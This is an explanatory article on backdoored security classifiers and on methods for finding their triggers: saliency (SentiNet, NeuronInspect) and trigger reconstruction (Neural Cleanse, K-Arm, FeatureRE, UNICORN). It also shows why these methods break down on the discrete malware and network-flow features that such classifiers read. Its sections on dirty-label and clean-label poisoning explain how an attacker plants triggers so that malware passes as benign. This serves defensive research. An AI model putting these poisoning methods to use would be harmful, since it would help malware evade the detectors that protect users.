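# Finding backdoor triggers in malware and network-traffic classifiers with saliency and trigger reconstruction

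## Backdoors and the features that security classifiers read

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the output it forces is called the target label. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

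Security software is an obvious target for such an attack. Antivirus products and network monitors increasingly rely on classifiers, which learn from labeled examples to sort files or connections into "malicious" and "benign". A malware author who plants a backdoor in one of these classifiers can then get malware past it by adding the trigger. Most methods for finding triggers were developed for image classifiers, whose input is a grid of pixels. Security classifiers take very different inputs, which causes many of the difficulties in finding their triggers.

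### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack on image classifiers. In its main scenario, a user pays an outside party to train a neural network and accepts the result if its accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. The dishonest trainer adds images with a small mark to the training set and gives them a label of their choice. The network learns both to do the normal task and to assign that label to marked images. One network in the paper classified stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The network passes the user's check because the validation images contain no stickers.

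In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to training samples and gives them false labels. Against a malware classifier, that would mean inserting malware with the trigger and marking it "benign". Attackers can rarely do this. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that security companies get many of their training files from platforms where anyone can submit a file, but a pool of antivirus engines supplies the labels. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public malware dataset, uses a typical labeling rule. It counts a file as benign if no engine flags it on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products do.

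In clean-label poisoning, the attacker doesn't need to control the labels. The attacker builds and submits harmless programs that carry the trigger, the engines correctly label them benign, and a company trains its classifier on them. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to malware. If F is the classifier that clean training would have produced and F_b is the backdoored one, the attacker wants F_b(x) = F(x) for every clean input x, and F_b(x) = "benign" for every malicious input x that carries the trigger.

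Severi and colleagues use density to explain why correctly labeled poisoned samples do damage. The poisoned samples form a cluster that shares a few unusual feature values, and training shifts the boundary between the classes to fit the cluster. Ordinary samples nearby counteract this shift, so the attack works best where there are few of them or where the model already had little confidence.

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs that receive the target label. If a model catches 1,000 malicious files, and 950 of them pass as benign after the attacker adds the trigger to all of them, the rate is 95%. Some papers report the complement. Severi and colleagues, for example, give the model's remaining accuracy on triggered malware, so a low number means a strong attack.

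### What the classifiers read

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable format, which consists of headers followed by sections of code and data. A classifier can take a file's raw bytes as input, as the neural network MalConv does, or a summary computed from the file. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released summaries of 1.1 million files and the code that computes them. A decision-tree model trained on those summaries beat MalConv in the paper's comparison.

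An EMBER summary includes plain measurements, such as file size and the number of imported functions (functions that the program borrows from system libraries). Another 256 numbers record how often each byte value occurs. Programs can import any number of functions, but a classifier needs a vector of fixed length, so EMBER hashes the function names. A fixed formula assigns each library-and-function name to one of 1,024 bins, and the vector records only the bins. Two unrelated names can land in the same bin. Joyce and colleagues report that the current version of the format has 2,568 numbers per file, up from 2,381 in the previous version.

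*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced the standard feature format for Android apps. Its system extracts text strings from an app's code and its manifest (the file in which the app declares what it needs). These strings include requested permissions, calls to sensitive system functions, and network addresses. Each distinct string in the dataset becomes a yes/no feature. There are about 545,000 features, and any single app has a "yes" for only a tiny fraction of them.

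DREBIN's classifier gives each feature a weight, scores an app by adding up the weights of its features, and labels the app malware if the score is above a threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 0 and a malicious app scores 2.0. To plant a backdoor, an attacker picks two permissions that few apps request and submits harmless apps that request both. Training lowers the two weights, say to −1.2 each. When the attacker adds both permissions to the malicious app, its score drops to −0.4 and the classifier labels it benign.

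Network classifiers mostly read flow records. *A new method for flow-based network intrusion detection* (2019) defines a flow as a set of packets that travel between two endpoints within a time interval and share the same identifying fields, such as source and destination address. A flow record describes the whole set in one row. NetFlow, a format Cisco developed in 1996, is the de facto industry standard. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) points out that NetFlow features come from packet headers alone, so they remain available when the packet contents are encrypted.

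The features are counts, sizes and times. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) adds ten timing features to an existing set of 43, which includes flow duration and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. Eight of the ten are the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation of inter-arrival times, the gaps between consecutive packets, in each direction. CICFlowMeter computes more than 80 statistics per flow, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025). *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses 30 features.

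Here are a few entries from each format. The EMBER values come from samples printed in Anderson and Roth's paper, and the DREBIN values come from samples printed in the paper by Arp and colleagues. The bytes are a common opening of a Windows program, and the network flow is made up.

| Input | Short sample |
|---|---|
| Windows file, raw bytes | 77, 90, 144, 0, 3, 0, … |
| Windows file, EMBER summary | file size 33,334; imported functions 41; exported functions 0; text strings 170 |
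| Android app, DREBIN | wifi hardware 0; telephony hardware 1; SEND_SMS permission 1; DELETE_PACKAGES permission 0 |
| Flow record, one direction | packets 3; bytes 520; duration 40 ms; gaps: minimum 10 ms, maximum 30 ms, average 20 ms |

### Feature space and problem space

All of these formats except raw bytes put a layer of computation between the real object and the classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) gives the standard account of that layer. It distinguishes the problem space, which is the set of real objects such as working apps or valid traffic, from the feature space, which is the set of numerical vectors the classifier reads. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector x = φ(z), and for software this mapping usually has no inverse.

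One reason is that different objects can share a vector. The made-up flow above has three packets with gaps of 10 and 30 milliseconds, and swapping the gaps leaves every number in the row unchanged. DREBIN records whether an app contains a call but not how often or in what order the app makes it, so two apps that behave differently can have the same vector. Hashing also loses information, because many possible names can fill the same EMBER bin and the bin doesn't record which one did.

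The other reason is that some vectors match no possible file or connection. In a one-way flow, the gaps between packets must add up to the duration, so three packets with an average gap of 20 milliseconds last exactly 40 milliseconds, and a row that gives a duration of 90 milliseconds is impossible. Likewise, a Windows file cannot have more writable sections than total sections.

Even a vector that matches some file may be useless to an attacker, because the altered malware must still work. This requirement is the functional constraint. Pierazzi and colleagues divide it and some related requirements into four questions about any change to an object: which edits the attacker can make, whether the program still behaves as before, whether it would look plausible to a person who inspected it, and whether the change would survive routine processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

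Meeting these demands can also change features the attacker didn't mean to change, which the same paper calls side-effect features. Say an attacker wants to switch on one feature by adding a call to a system function. The call needs valid parameters and may need other code that the app lacks, and each addition can switch on other features. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect, the classifier receives x + δ + η. The same inserted code can produce a different η in each host program, and the attacker generally can't work out η in advance.

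Severi and colleagues wrote a tool to put triggers into working Windows files, using the first version of EMBER, which has 2,351 features. They excluded hashed features, because an attacker cannot easily work backward from a bin to an edit of the file, and that left 35. Many of these depended on one another. Adding a writable section, for instance, also raises the total section count. In the end, the tool could reliably set 17 features. An attacker might be able to set more, since the tool was general-purpose and the choice of features was cautious. Even so, the attacker has much less freedom than with an image, where they can set any pixel to any legal value without changing the others.

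Defenders face this gap too. A computer search over feature vectors may find a small pattern that forces the answer "benign" but corresponds to no file that anyone could build, so defenders need a separate check. For a set of backdoored PDF classifiers, the organizers of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoor detection, used a tool that tests whether an altered vector maps back to a valid document. They kept only the samples that passed, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

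### Three different detection questions

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean at least three things, which studies often fail to distinguish. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) sort defenses by whether they inspect single inputs, training datasets or trained models. Sorting them by what the defender wants to know is more useful for judging whether a method finds triggers.

The question *Is this model backdoored?* calls for one verdict per model. A company that buys or downloads a model may have only that model and some clean data of its own. TrojAI started from this case and assumed no access to the original training data. It did give contestants other models, labeled clean or poisoned, to learn from, though some later rounds provided only one of each. A defender may also have a reference model, trusted to be clean, to compare with the suspect model. Some methods reach a verdict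 from statistics of the suspect model's weights, without running any inputs. These methods can correctly detect a backdoor without indicating what the trigger is.

*Which features form the trigger?* The answer is a list of features and their values. The defender needs the model and normally some clean inputs to test candidate patterns on. The training set also helps a great deal, since a poisoned training set contains the trigger. Antivirus companies usually train their own classifiers, as Yang and colleagues note, so they have the training set but don't know which files in it are poisoned.

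To decide whether a particular input carries the trigger, the defender has a running model, the suspicious file or connection, and perhaps clean examples for comparison. A detector might flag the input because of unusual activity inside the model, without identifying any features.

Two well-known methods for images are Neural Cleanse, which searches the model for a trigger, and SentiNet, which starts with an input that may contain one. Reese and colleagues report that models nobody has attacked often pick up natural triggers, small patterns that force a wrong output because the model learned a misleading shortcut. A search could find a natural trigger in a model that also has a planted one. An analyst would then correctly conclude that the model is backdoored but list the wrong features.

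### Attribution and AUC

Attribution, also called saliency, gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one decision. In DREBIN, the score of a feature that the app contains is its weight. For more complicated models, many studies use SHAP, which splits the model's output into one contribution per feature using a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

A high attribution score shows that a feature influenced the classifier's output, but ordinary features do this too, so the score alone doesn't identify a trigger. Each attribution also applies to only one input. In DREBIN, a trigger feature that is absent from an app contributes nothing to the classifier's score for that app, so attributions for clean apps may never show it. An analyst can instead read the weights of a linear model directly, but a neural network has no single list of feature weights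 to read.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. TrojAI adopted it as its main metric after trying cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes and had led teams to spend their time adjusting the output probabilities of detectors that were already fairly accurate. Because AUC depends only on how the detector ranks models, it doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still flag many clean models if the threshold is badly chosen.

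## How triggers are found in image classifiers

Saliency methods look for the trigger among the pixels an image classifier relies on, while reconstruction methods search for a pattern of pixels that would force a given label. Both depend on properties of images that program files and network flows may not share.

### Cutting out the suspicious region

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, designed a test for a single suspicious image. A heat map of influential pixels can't by itself tell a trigger from an ordinary object. But a trigger keeps its effect when someone pastes it onto another picture, while a small piece of an ordinary object usually doesn't. SentiNet tests for this in five steps:

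1. The classifier labels the image, and a technique called Grad-CAM draws a heat map for that label. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by how strongly the label's score responds to it, adds them up and keeps the positive values.
2. SentiNet keeps the region where the heat map exceeds 15% of its maximum. This region may include the real object, so SentiNet also draws heat maps for other labels that parts of the image suggest, and subtracts them.
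3. It pastes the remaining region onto clean images (100 in the experiments) and counts how many of them switch to the suspicious label.
4. It repeats the pasting with the region's contents replaced by noise, and records the classifier's average confidence. If noise lowers the confidence a lot, the region may be changing labels just by covering things up.
5. It compares the two numbers with those from clean images and flags the input if they fall outside the normal range.

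On a face-recognition network, the trigger fooled the classifier on 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 365 of these attacks. It wrongly flagged only one or two of 400 clean images, depending on the noise pattern. SentiNet did worse on a road-sign detector from *BadNets*, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean images (13%). The trigger there was a yellow flower on a stop sign. Chou and colleagues attribute the worse results to coarser heat maps, since the layer Grad-CAM used in this network had a 12×12 grid instead of 16×16.

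SentiNet also caught 333 of 338 successful attacks with an adversarial patch, a pattern an attacker computes to fool a network nobody has poisoned. That is useful for blocking attacks, but it means an alarm doesn't show that the model is backdoored.

Attackers who know about SentiNet can try to design a patch that leaves little trace on the heat map. In the paper's tests, this weakened the patch, and only about 10% of attempts both fooled the classifier and evaded Grad-CAM. Large triggers are a more serious problem because they cover so much of the clean images that the noise control stops being informative. Chou and colleagues also list two other kinds of trigger as open problems, those split into several pieces and those made for a single image. They tested images with two patches, and the heat map covered both 97.4% of the time. But each patch could fool the network on its own, so the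 test provides little evidence about triggers whose pieces work only in combination.

### Comparing heat maps across labels

SentiNet needs an image that contains the trigger, and a company vetting a new model usually has none. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) tries to detect backdoors from clean images alone. It draws a heat map for every label the classifier can give, including labels that are wrong for the image, and checks whether one label's heat maps are unusual.

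NeuronInspect's heat maps can highlight a trigger's pixels even in an image without the trigger, because the maps use gradients. The gradient at a pixel measures how much a label's score would change if that pixel changed slightly, so the trigger doesn't have to be present for the gradient to be high. In DREBIN's linear model, for example, the gradient for a feature is its weight, whether or not the app has the feature. NeuronInspect drops negative gradients because it is meant to find pixels that would raise the score.

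If M is a heat map, NeuronInspect computes three numbers for each label:

- Sparseness is the sum of |M| over all pixels. It is low when the heat map highlights only a small area.
- Smoothness is the sum of |∇²M|, which measures how abruptly each pixel differs from its neighbors. It is low when the highlighted pixels form a solid patch.
- Persistence compares heat maps from different images. The method turns each map into a grid of zeros and ones, combines the grids with the exclusive-or operation, and counts the ones that remain. For two images, this is the number of pixels where the maps disagree.

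The target label of a backdoor should score low on all three, since the same small patch matters in every image. NeuronInspect takes a weighted sum of the three scores and looks for a label with an unusually low total, using an anomaly index with a threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse, explained below, uses the same kind of test.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, the index was 1.77 for a clean model and between 3.64 and 6.67 for models with triggers of 1 to 16 pixels. Huang and colleagues also created 20 backdoored cases by varying the trigger's pattern, position and size in a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign. NeuronInspect identified only the correct label in all 20 cases. Neural Cleanse did so in 11 and missed all four of the largest triggers. NeuronInspect also took less than a tenth of the time.

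These results are good, but the test was narrow. The tables include only one clean model per dataset, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the weights differ between the datasets. When Huang and colleagues tried each measure separately on one traffic-sign model, neither sparseness nor smoothness reached the threshold. Persistence found the target label but also flagged two labels that were not targets.

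### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) describes the approach that most later reconstruction methods build on. Suppose a planted trigger makes the network label any image "speed limit". Then the smallest pattern that forces this label can be no larger than the trigger. Forcing any other label should take a bigger change, because no trigger was planted for it. A defender can therefore find the smallest forcing pattern for every label and check whether one is unusually small.

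A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a color for each pixel, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far that color replaces the original. Applying the candidate to an image x gives (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the trigger covers it completely. For a label y_t, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and Δ that minimize, over a set of clean images,

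ℓ(y_t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

Here f is the classifier. The loss ℓ is large when the classifier's output is far from y_t, so the first term is small for candidates that force the label. The second term is the trigger's size, measured as the sum of the mask values, multiplied by a weight λ. At each step, the search uses gradients to change m and Δ slightly and lower the total. It also adjusts λ as it runs so that the candidate still forces the label on more than 99% of the images.

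Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every label and compares the resulting sizes. It takes their median, then the median distance from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant, 1.4826, makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the trigger sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. In an invented example, five labels have trigger sizes of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 80. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. Multiplying it by the constant gives 14.8, so the last label has an index of 80/14.8, or about 5.4, and Neural Cleanse flags it.

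The Neural Cleanse paper tested its method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. One classified handwritten digits, one classified traffic signs, and four recognized faces from sets of 65 to 2,622 people. All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The method flagged the correct target label each time, but it also flagged labels that had no backdoor: 23 in one face-recognition network and one in another.

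Comparing the sizes of reconstructed triggers fails when the planted trigger is large. In the traffic-sign network, whose images are 32×32 pixels, a planted square larger than 14×14 led to a reconstructed trigger about as large as that of an ordinary label. The comparison also becomes unreliable when many labels have backdoors, because small reconstructed triggers are then no longer unusual. With more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels infected, the index was unreliable, though the search still found the correct trigger for each infected label.

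### How closely reconstructions match the planted trigger

To learn which features form the trigger, a defender must do more than correctly detect that a classifier has a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the triggers they planted or obtained with those their search found. A trigger's size is the sum of its mask values, so it may not be a whole number.

| Network | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
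|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The reconstructed trigger had the same position and roughly the same appearance as the planted square in the first four networks, but differed in both in the last two. Every reconstructed trigger still made the network output the target label at least 97.5% of the time. The attackers had made the last two backdoors by tuning particular neurons, so a wider range of patterns could activate them, and the search found the smallest.

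This difference mattered when the researchers used the reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to switch off in the network with the square trigger. Switching them off cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network on correctly labeled images with the reconstructed trigger added cut the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%. Retraining on clean images alone cut it to 10.9%, so most of the reduction didn't depend on reconstructing the trigger accurately.

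### Faster searches and fewer false alarms

Searching every label is slow. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per label for the network that recognizes 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. They reduced this to 1.3 hours by starting a search for every label but finishing only the most promising ones. The search takes much longer if a backdoor affects only one class of input, because the defender must then search every pair of original and target labels.

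Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, treated the search for a backdoor's target label as a scheduling problem. A model with N labels requires N searches for general backdoors and N(N − 1) for those that affect one class, which makes 529 searches for 23 labels. Their method, K-Arm, is based on the "multi-armed bandit" problem of dividing plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. It runs every search briefly, then repeatedly chooses one to continue. It usually picks the search whose trigger is shrinking fastest or is already smallest, but 30% of the time it picks at random, so that it can return to searches that start slowly. The random picks matter because the true target label often doesn't have the smallest trigger at first. In samples of backdoored models, it had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of cases after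 the opening phase, and in about 90% by the end.

K-Arm also tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural triggers. If two traffic signs look alike, changing a few pixels may be enough to make even a clean model mistake one for the other, and the reverse change should be equally easy. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches for triggers in both directions and favors pairs of classes whose two triggers differ greatly in size.

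Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on models from the first four rounds of the TrojAI program. In the first round, whose models had five labels each, K-Arm reached an AUC of 0.90 and Neural Cleanse 0.73. In the next three rounds, Neural Cleanse was too slow to produce a result, taking more than 30,000 seconds per model. K-Arm took between 200 and 350 seconds and had AUCs of 0.89 to 0.91. Without the two-way check, its AUCs fell to between 0.76 and 0.80, so natural triggers were a major source of error. For its final decision, K-Arm classifies a model as backdoored if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, which was 300 for the TrojAI models, and doesn't compare labels.

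Reconstructed triggers can also be scattered specks that no attacker would have planted. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds a preference for masks with few connected pieces. Its method, TopoTrigger, treats the mask as a landscape, with higher values as higher ground. As an imaginary water level drops, peaks emerge as islands, and shorter ones later merge with taller ones. TopoTrigger penalizes every peak except the most prominent by the square of how far the water drops between the peak emerging and merging. This pushes the search toward a single patch but leaves its shape and size open.

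TopoTrigger searches for a trigger by pushing the image classifier away from the correct label, without choosing a target label in advance. This saves time but may lead to the wrong target, so TopoTrigger runs the search several times and rewards candidate triggers that differ from earlier ones. A second classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then uses the candidates' shapes and colors, and the neural activations they cause, to predict whether the image classifier is backdoored.

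### Triggers that aren't patches

All these methods look for a fixed pattern of pixels, but an attacker can also use a photo filter that tints the whole picture, or a slight warping that bends its lines. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger, so guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was 88% for patches that work on every class, 53% for patches that work on one class, 55% and 45% for two photo filters, and 65% for warping. The search for the warping trigger produced a pattern so large that it looked like an ordinary feature of the target class.

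BEAGLE starts from a few captured images that contain triggers, identifies the type of trigger, and builds a search for that type. With ten such images per attack, it was 88% to 98% accurate on the same five tests. This helps against a known type of attack, but a defender facing a new type has no captured images to start from.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for something that stays constant inside the network when the pixels don't. A warping trigger changes each image differently, yet the network responds with the same label every time. The researchers found that triggered images produce nearly the same activations in a small group of neurons, whatever else is in the picture. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for such a group. If a is the list of activations in a late layer, it looks for a mask m over neurons and a set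 of values t such that m·a = m·t for triggered images. (The paper calls these activations "feature space", which here means the vectors a classifier takes as input.)

FeatureRE also trains a small network to alter the images, so the trigger can be any transformation. During the search, the altered image must stay close to the original. The mask may select only about 5% of the neurons, and those neurons must respond almost identically across images. FeatureRE classifies the model as backdoored if the trigger it finds forces a label more than 80% of the time.

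Wang, Mei and colleagues compared it with K-Arm on classifiers of small photographs, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack:

| Trigger | K-Arm accuracy | FeatureRE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 50% | 93% |
| Warping | 73% | 93% |
| Different pattern for each image | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm was slightly better than FeatureRE on the patches it was designed for, but at or near chance on two of the other triggers. FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped to 65% on models trained so that trigger activations mixed with ordinary ones. That training also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images to about 87%, compared with 94% for models with an ordinary patch backdoor.

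The same group generalized the search further. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, describe a triggered image as

φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

where φ converts the image to some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. With other choices of φ, the formula can describe filters, warping, or changes to the precision of the color values. UNICORN learns φ and its inverse with two neural networks while it searches for m and t, and it keeps FeatureRE's idea that trigger activations should work regardless of the rest of the image.

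Across eight attacks, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers forced the target label 95.6% of the time on average. In a comparison on one type of network, its reconstruction of a warping trigger worked 99.95% of the time, compared with 62–65% for four earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and TopoTrigger. These figures come from models already known to be backdoored, so they measure reconstruction, not detection. A search this flexible could also find a transformation that forces a label without using the backdoor, which is why UNICORN constrains the activations.

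### Image trigger reconstruction in 2026

The test results above, which date from 2018 to 2023, are best read as a history of the assumptions each method dropped. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, observed that each defense targets a specific class of attacks and usually works well only under certain conditions. The later results fit that description. Reconstruction works well for small, fixed patches, and FeatureRE and UNICORN extended it to several other triggers in the tests reported in their own papers.

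The final report of the TrojAI program, published in February 2026, still uses TopoTrigger to illustrate reconstruction for image classifiers. Reese and colleagues say the main challenge is the vast number of possible triggers, and that the search often produces many candidates. They also say that favoring connected patches and rewarding variety both improve detection. So even on images, success depends on a good guess about what the trigger looks like.

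### What these methods assume

Five assumptions run through this work, although no single method needs all of them in full:

- The trigger is small. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm treat a small forcing pattern as the sign of a backdoor, and SentiNet needs a region that doesn't cover most of the picture it is pasted on.
- The trigger is the same for all inputs. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every image, and NeuronInspect expects the same pixels to matter each time. FeatureRE allows the pixels to vary but expects the same response from certain neurons.
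- The trigger is spatially compact. SentiNet cuts out a region, NeuronInspect rewards smooth patches, and TopoTrigger penalizes separate pieces. Neural Cleanse is an exception, because its size penalty is the same wherever the pixels are.
- Pixels vary continuously. The reconstruction methods move toward a trigger in small steps, passing through masks with values such as 0.4. In an image, that is a legitimate blend of two colors.
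- There are many classes to compare. Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect look for one label that differs from the rest, but with only two labels, both lie equally far from the median and neither can stand out. K-Arm and FeatureRE use fixed thresholds instead, which someone must choose to suit the kind of model.

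## What the mathematics predicts for discrete and constrained features

Program files, apps and flow records violate most of the assumptions behind the image methods. Arithmetic on small invented examples can show how each failure happens, but not how often it happens in real classifiers.

### Why two labels give no outlier

Malware classifiers usually have only two labels, "malicious" and "benign". That alone makes the outlier test in Neural Cleanse unusable, because the test looks for a label where the smallest pattern that forces inputs into it is far below the median size.

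Let the two pattern sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes lie (b − a)/2 away from it. The median of those two equal distances, the MAD, is therefore also (b − a)/2. Both labels get the same anomaly index:

((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With only two labels, the pattern sizes cancel out of the index. Patterns of 1 and 1,000 features give the same index as patterns of 99 and 100, and the index can never pass the threshold of 2. If the sizes are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse on the assumption that most labels have no backdoor, which can't be true when one of two labels has one.

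A third label makes the test possible but fragile, because the result depends on how close together the two larger sizes are. With three labels, the MAD is the distance from the middle size to whichever of the other two is closer. If the sizes are 90, 100 and 102, the MAD is 2 and the smallest pattern has an index of 3.4, so Neural Cleanse flags it. If they are 90, 100 and 104, the MAD is 4 and the index is 1.7, so Neural Cleanse doesn't flag it.

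K-Arm's fixed size limit avoids this problem, but one limit may not suit all data. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) found in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that a suitable limit varied between image datasets, partly because larger images led to larger masks. The limit would presumably also have to differ between an app format with 545,000 features and a flow record with 43.

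Xiang and colleagues proposed measuring whether a pattern transfers between samples instead of how large it is. Their method takes a clean sample, finds a very small change that flips its label, and tries the same change on other samples of that class. The "expected transferability" (ET) is the share of those other samples that flip, averaged over many starting samples. A planted trigger should flip nearly all the samples, while in a clean model each sample should need its own change.

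The method flags a label if ET is above ½. To see where this number comes from, draw two random samples from a class. Let P_both be the probability that each one's change also flips the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. The remaining probability, 1 − P_both − P_neither, covers pairs where the change works in one direction only. Adding up the two directions gives 2·ET = 2·P_both + (1 − P_both − P_neither), so

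ET = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither)

ET is above ½ exactly when changes transfer both ways more often than neither way. On two-class image problems, the method fully identified the backdoors in 136 of 145 classifiers whose trigger was a faint added pattern, with no false alarms on 145 clean classifiers. For patch triggers, it succeeded on 103 of 105 backdoored classifiers and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. Xiang and colleagues say the approach also applies outside images, but they tested it only on images. Their proof that two-way transfer is rare in clean models also assumes continuous inputs.

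### Fractions, categories and linked statistics

A mask value of 0.4 can blend two colors in an image, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. When Yang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to an Android malware classifier, they set mask values above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0.

After this rounding, a mask that flipped the label may no longer do so. In a hypothetical example, a linear classifier labels any score above 0 as malware, and a malicious app scores 2.2. The app lacks ten features that each have a weight of −0.5. A mask of 0.45 on all ten lowers the score by 10 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 2.25, enough to flip the label. But every mask value is below 0.5, so the rounded mask is empty and the score stays at 2.2.

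A different mask, with four values of 1 and one of 0.5, has the same total size and lowers the score by the same amount. It rounds to four features, which lower the score by only 2.0, so the app still counts as malware. The smallest pattern that works has five features. The size penalty in Neural Cleanse depends only on a mask's total, so it does not favor either mask. A defender can test the rounded pattern, but if it fails, another pattern of whole features may still work.

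Gradient-based search is harder still on decision trees, such as those in the EMBER model. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction to follow.

Categories add another restriction, because classifiers often encode a category as a group of yes/no features, exactly one of which is on. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) notes that a trigger might break this rule and so become easier to detect. Suppose a flow record has one feature each for the protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP, so that a TCP flow is (1, 0, 0). A search that can only switch features on might propose (1, 1, 0), a flow that uses both TCP and UDP. If the TCP feature has weight +1 and the UDP feature has weight −1, this impossible row lowers the score by 1, while the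 valid row (0, 1, 0) lowers it by 2, so the search underestimates how much an attacker could lower the score by switching from TCP to UDP.

The version of Neural Cleanse that Yang and colleagues used relies on the formula (1 − m)·x + m, which can add a feature but never remove one. This suits app permissions, which are usually safer to add than to remove, but the formula can't represent a change of category.

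Flow statistics depend on each other even more closely. The earlier three-packet flow has gaps of 10 and 30 milliseconds, which average 20. A search might find that raising the minimum alone to 25 flips the label, but no flow can have a minimum gap of 25 and an average of 20. An attacker who stretches the shorter gap to 25 milliseconds gets an average of 27.5 and a duration of 55, and the classifier may label that row differently from the one the search found.

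In longer flows, the minimum and maximum gaps constrain the average less. With n gaps, the average can lie anywhere between ((n − 1)·min + max)/n and (min + (n − 1)·max)/n. For ten gaps with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, the average can be anywhere from 12 to 28. The links between features also make a trigger's size hard to interpret, because delaying one packet can change several features at once.

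Spatial compactness has no meaning for most of these formats. As Pleiter and colleagues point out, the columns of a table have no spatial order. Because TopoTrigger favors connected patches, it would favor features that happen to have neighboring column numbers. Raw bytes are an exception, since an attacker can insert a contiguous block of them.

### Weak features that add up

Even a perfect search over valid patterns can return the wrong features. In another invented example, a linear classifier labels any file with a score above 0 as malware, and it gives a malicious file a score of 6.8. Five harmless features common in benign files have weights of −1.5 each. An attacker plants a backdoor using ten other features, and the poisoning changes each of their weights from −0.1 to −0.7. The file starts with none of these fifteen features, and no other change would lower its score.

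| Features added to the file | Score, clean model | Score, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Four natural | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Five natural | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Four natural, one planted | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ten planted | 5.8 | −0.2 |

The backdoor works, since the ten planted features flip the label only in the backdoored model. But in both models, the smallest pattern that flips the label consists of the five natural features. A search for the smallest pattern therefore returns the same five features for both models and misses the planted ten.

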